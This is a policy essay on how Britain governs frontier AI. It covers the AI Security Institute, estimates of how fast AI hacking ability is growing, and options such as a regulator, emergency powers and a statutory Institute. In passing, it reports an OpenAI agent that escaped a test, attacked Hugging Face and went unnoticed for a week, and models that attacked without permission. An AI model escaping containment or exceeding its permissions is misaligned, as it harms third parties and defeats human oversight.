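The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now saw the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that these systems' weaknesses could themselves threaten national security. Ministers had changed the Institute's direction without a vote in Parliament.

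Another advantage of informal bodies is that their experts can talk to foreign colleagues without waiting for a treaty. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead countries to co-operate on AI. Research by Chatham House, the London institute that published the paper, cites the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, when technical experts in different countries could work together outside normal diplomacy. It found that voluntary exchanges between AI safety experts had also helped to build agreement despite national differences.

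### How far AI moves between meetings

Narayan told Parliament in September that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. He was rounding up from 4.7 months, the estimate in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The estimate is based on tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. The Institute measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

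If the length of the tasks that the best models can do doubles every five months, it grows about 1.5-fold (2^(3/5)) between quarterly meetings of a Cabinet committee. If a bill takes 18 months to become law, the length grows about 12-fold (2^(18/5)) in that time. Starting from 16 minutes, the best models could do 24-minute tasks by the committee's next meeting and tasks of more than three hours by the time the bill passed.

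By early December 2026, for example, Parliament had been working on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for almost 13 months. At the same rate of growth, the tasks would have become more than five times as long in that period.

Other researchers have found a similar pace. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten professional security experts. It found that these capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. The Institute calculated from METR's results on software engineering, a broader skill, that the length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

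| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 times | 4.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.4 times | 8.9 times |
| The figure Narayan gave Parliament | 5 months | 1.5 times | 12 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 14 times |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 1.6 times | 20 times |

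The choice of estimate matters little over three months but a great deal over 18 months. A committee that meets every quarter can therefore misjudge the pace of AI and correct itself at the next meeting. Members of Parliament drafting a detailed law have to guess what models will be able to do when the law takes effect, and the estimates in the table differ by a factor of four.

These figures are not forecasts. The Institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer. Still, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

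By May 2026 the Institute was also struggling to measure the best models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks. To keep results comparable over time, the Institute limits how much text a model can process on each task, which lowers its score. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the Institute could not calculate a task length for them.

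The AI Security Institute needed harder tests, and over the following months it built them with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest was Zero Energy. According to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. The Institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

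The Institute was free to write new tests whenever it liked, and it still fell behind. A particular test written into law could therefore be useless before the law took effect.

### Longer tasks do not mean equal growth in danger

A model that can complete tasks 12 times as long does not cause 12 times as much harm. The Institute's May results included tests on small company networks that nobody was defending, and the model started with network access, whereas a real attacker has to get in first and then avoid being noticed. For Zero Energy, the Astra models also ran without their cyber safeguards, so those results do not show what a member of the public could do with the same models.

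The same skill can also help defenders. The government's pilot programmes, for example, used AI to fix its software. Whether AI's ability to complete longer tasks makes hospitals less safe depends on who gets the best models first and how quickly people install fixes.

Danger can also rise faster than the measured capability. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in an attack may be of limited use to an unskilled criminal, but could become extremely useful once it can do the tenth. The test measures what a model can do when told to attack, so it doesn't show whether a model will attack without permission, as some did in the summer of 2026. A committee that watched only the doubling time could miss that change in behaviour.

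### Where ad hoc bodies fall short

The most common complaint about the Institute is that it lacks legal power. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie calls it possibly the world's best fire alarm and wants the government to build "the sprinklers and fire exits too". He supports the Labour Party and co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the history of British AI policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire the Institute but make the same criticism. The Institute relies on the goodwill of AI companies, and they write that its early access to models has been under threat.

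Ritchie's main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company decided was too dangerous to release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic chose which businesses could use it early to strengthen their defences. The Institute tested the model, but the British government had no formal say in the plan. The American government later stopped people outside the United States from using Fable, another Anthropic model, after its release, and Britain had no say in that decision either.

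Ad hoc bodies also depend on the interest of whoever is prime minister. Shortly before Burnham took office, *Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe) reported that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that, within days of his taking office, members of the Lords were asking what would happen to AI funding after he broke up the science department. By the end of November he was chairing a committee on AI and warning of a "tipping point". Supporters of ad hoc bodies can fairly say that he responded to new evidence and that no law slowed him down. But a prime minister can lose interest just as quickly, and nothing obliges the next one to convene the committee.

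Parliament and the public see little of what these bodies do. Cabinet committees work in private, and MPs learned why the Institute had changed direction only after the change. A survey reported by Computer Weekly found that 84% of people feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI. A private committee pursuing both growth and safety is unlikely to reassure them.

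Another problem is that ministers often act only after something has gone wrong. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in October Narayan said Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" to suffer a major attack like the breach of Australia's healthcare system. The attack on the DWP came less than seven weeks later. The Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment to the cyber bill only after that attack, when the bill had been in Parliament for a year. The amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.

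Sometimes ministers cannot react because nobody has noticed the problem. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), the agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. A better committee could not have helped during that week, though a legal duty to monitor agents might have.

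Public attention can also move on quickly. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords, told Ahmed she "could not believe how far down" the news she had to scroll to find reports of that attack. Ritchie, by contrast, predicts that in every year until 2029 at least one AI incident will get more public attention than Mythos did. If he is right, ministers will keep AI in mind but may spend their time responding to the latest incident instead of preparing for the next one.

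### How people judged the 2026 measures

Berger is leading a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. More than 125 British lawmakers had supported it by the end of July. She called it significant that Burnham had given the AI minister a place at Cabinet meetings, but she also wanted guardrails and serious investment in British AI, because the country relied completely on American and Chinese models. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who endorsed the campaign, wanted a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies can sell new medicines. Such a body would be very different from an AI Cabinet Committee.

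After Burnham's announcement of 30 November, the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* and Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) both discussed what he could do in practice. Barker, writing for The Week, thought Burnham's timetable for an international agreement "could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office. On the morning of 2 December, Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account in case an attack put the first out of action. That is sensible advice for coping with an attack, but it does nothing to make one less likely.

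Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but only if the United States and China join. The American government did not seem willing that autumn. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reports that Donald Trump had called talk of AI risks a hoax and argued that slowing American companies would help China. The White House had also reportedly warned G20 members against new global regulation.

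Some critics were more worried about growth. In July UnHerd (2026) objected to reports that Burnham's advisers wanted to move away from an AI strategy centred on the United States, and asked whom they would move towards, since America and China dominate the industry.

Narayan doubted the most extreme warnings. At the Labour conference in September, journalists asked him about a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said the government had to take such warnings seriously, but he worried more about cyber attacks, then about chemical and biological weapons and models that went beyond their instructions. He thought it would take many further steps for any of these to threaten human survival. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said he was "not forecasting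 Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought the security services should start thinking about AI systems that might evade human control.

Much of the argument about a new law depends on which of these dangers matters most. If the main danger is criminals using AI to attack computers, ministers can do a lot without legal power over AI developers, such as repairing government software, training staff and making hospitals keep backups. But if the danger comes from the models themselves, only the developer can reduce it at the source, and ministers need some way to make the developer act. Narayan said in the same interview that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He seems to have meant mainly that stronger defences were needed, but the remark also supports the case for a regulator.

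### A regulator for the most powerful models

The most ambitious alternative is a regulator for frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a flexible one that works from broad principles instead of detailed rules. In his later article, Ritchie wants the regulator to enforce the promises companies made at the Seoul summit.

Ritchie argues that regulating frontier developers directly would mean less regulation for most businesses. If the government wants models to resist jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), it can require this of each frontier developer, which has the expertise to do it. Otherwise, it must require it of thousands of businesses that use the models but cannot change how they work. He compares this to cars, where some rules govern how people drive and others require manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

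Broad principles also suit a fast-changing technology. Parliament could legislate a duty to keep severe risks below a set level, and the regulator could change the tests whenever advances in models made them outdated. The regulator would also need to look beyond new releases. In the spring of 2026 the Institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A rule that applied only to new product launches might not have covered that version.

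Jonathan Reynolds's fear that companies would keep their best models out of Britain applies to any such regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* concedes that Britain has limited leverage, with neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the European Union's market power. Ritchie replies that a regulator does not have to block anything. He thinks the power to say no would give Britain more leverage with companies and other governments, and a working British system would give it something to offer in international talks. This is plausible for a company that earns a lot of money in Britain, but much less so for one that could do without British customers.

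A harder objection is that Britain may need the most powerful models to defend itself. If someone used an American model to create a new virus, a British ban on the model would not keep the virus out, and British scientists might want a similar model to look for a cure. Ritchie accepts that the argument has some merit, but he says it works best when defence is easier than attack, and that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one. His reply is stronger for biology than for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to repair their systems.

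A regulator could also make companies less open with the Institute, since anything they told its testers might lead to a penalty. Ritchie takes this more seriously than the other objections. He would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they could share, and he points out that companies already trust the Institute not to pass their secrets to existing regulators. But if the regulator could not use the Institute's results, it would need its own testers, recruited from the same small group of people that the Institute and the AI companies are competing for.

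Ritchie also cites polls in which 89% of people wanted an independent AI regulator and 85% wanted stronger laws. Even among the 16% most hopeful about AI, 79% wanted stronger laws. These majorities might shrink if people had to wait longer for a popular product.

### Emergency powers kept in reserve

Standing emergency powers would be narrower and would not become outdated as easily. Parliament does not need to predict which capability will make a model dangerous if ministers can act against any AI system that causes a serious emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several members of Parliament have proposed versions of these powers. Officials could also prepare and rehearse the orders in advance.

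The weakness of these powers is that ministers can use them only in an emergency. Over 18 months, the length of tasks that models can complete could grow 12-fold without ministers being able to point to a day when an emergency began. By the time they could use the powers, a dangerous model might already be running in thousands of organisations.

Supporters could make a late response less likely by adding a duty on companies to report serious incidents, as the Commons business committee wants, and by agreeing in advance what evidence would trigger the powers. Britain's limited reach over computers abroad is harder to fix. Ahmed reported in July that members of both main American parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. An American law of that kind could cover companies and data centres that a British order could not, but the American government would decide whether to use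 it.

### An Institute with its own Act

A smaller reform would keep the AI Security Institute's current role but give the Institute a basis in law. Kyle promised this in 2024, and the Commons committee wants the law to guarantee the Institute's access to models. With a legal basis, a prime minister could no longer abolish or redirect the Institute by announcement alone. Staff would also know their jobs would survive an election, which might help the Institute keep people who could earn far more at a company.

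A right of access would also reduce a problem that Ritchie sees in voluntary testing. Once the Institute tells a company about a new risk, the company can no longer claim ignorance if someone later sues it for negligence. As models become more dangerous, a cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against letting the Institute test them. That advice would matter much less if the law required testing.

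However, companies may help the Institute less if the law forces them to hand over their models. Much of what the Institute has learned came from co-operation that would be hard to specify in an Act, such as tests of OpenAI's models without their usual safeguards. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) says the Institute is already following "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The law could at least reduce companies' fears by giving the Institute a right to examine models but no power to punish anyone or stop a release.

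A British right of access would be weakest if the American government opposed it. An American developer told by its own government not to share a model with foreign testers would probably obey and accept whatever penalty Britain could impose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the Institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies. It could, for example, test models after their release or help hospitals check the AI systems they buy. It needs no company's permission to test a model that anyone can download. But through this work, ministers would learn of a danger only after the public had the model.

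### A committee together with a law

Ministers could keep the AI Cabinet Committee and still adopt any of these reforms. The committee would decide how much risk the country should accept and settle disputes between departments. The Institute would keep changing its tests, and a regulator would make decisions about particular companies. Each could work at its own speed. Ministers can meet at a day's notice, while Parliament might revise the law only every few years.

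Bank regulation offers some support for this approach. Chatham House found that technical expertise became a bigger part of regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Ritchie draws his lesson from the years before the crisis, when light regulation looked good for growth until people discovered how much risk the banks had taken.

The main danger of combining a committee with a regulator is that the committee might interfere in the regulator's decisions. Its members are supposed to promote AI as well as manage it safely, and a prime minister worried about investment could press the regulator to approve a model it had doubts about. Parliament could prevent the worst of this by letting only the regulator decide on individual models and by requiring ministers to publish any instructions they gave it. The committee could still set general policy, and it would be needed for tasks that no regulator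 could handle, such as asking the American government to help with a model running in California.

The law would take time to pass, and the ad hoc bodies would have to manage until then. Rishi Sunak presented the Institute in 2023 as a way to learn enough to legislate well. Ritchie has since had to answer people who say that Britain does not need a regulator because it already has the Institute. The Institute's success has given ministers a reason to put the law off, but it has also made the law easier to write, because officials now know much more about what to ask companies for.
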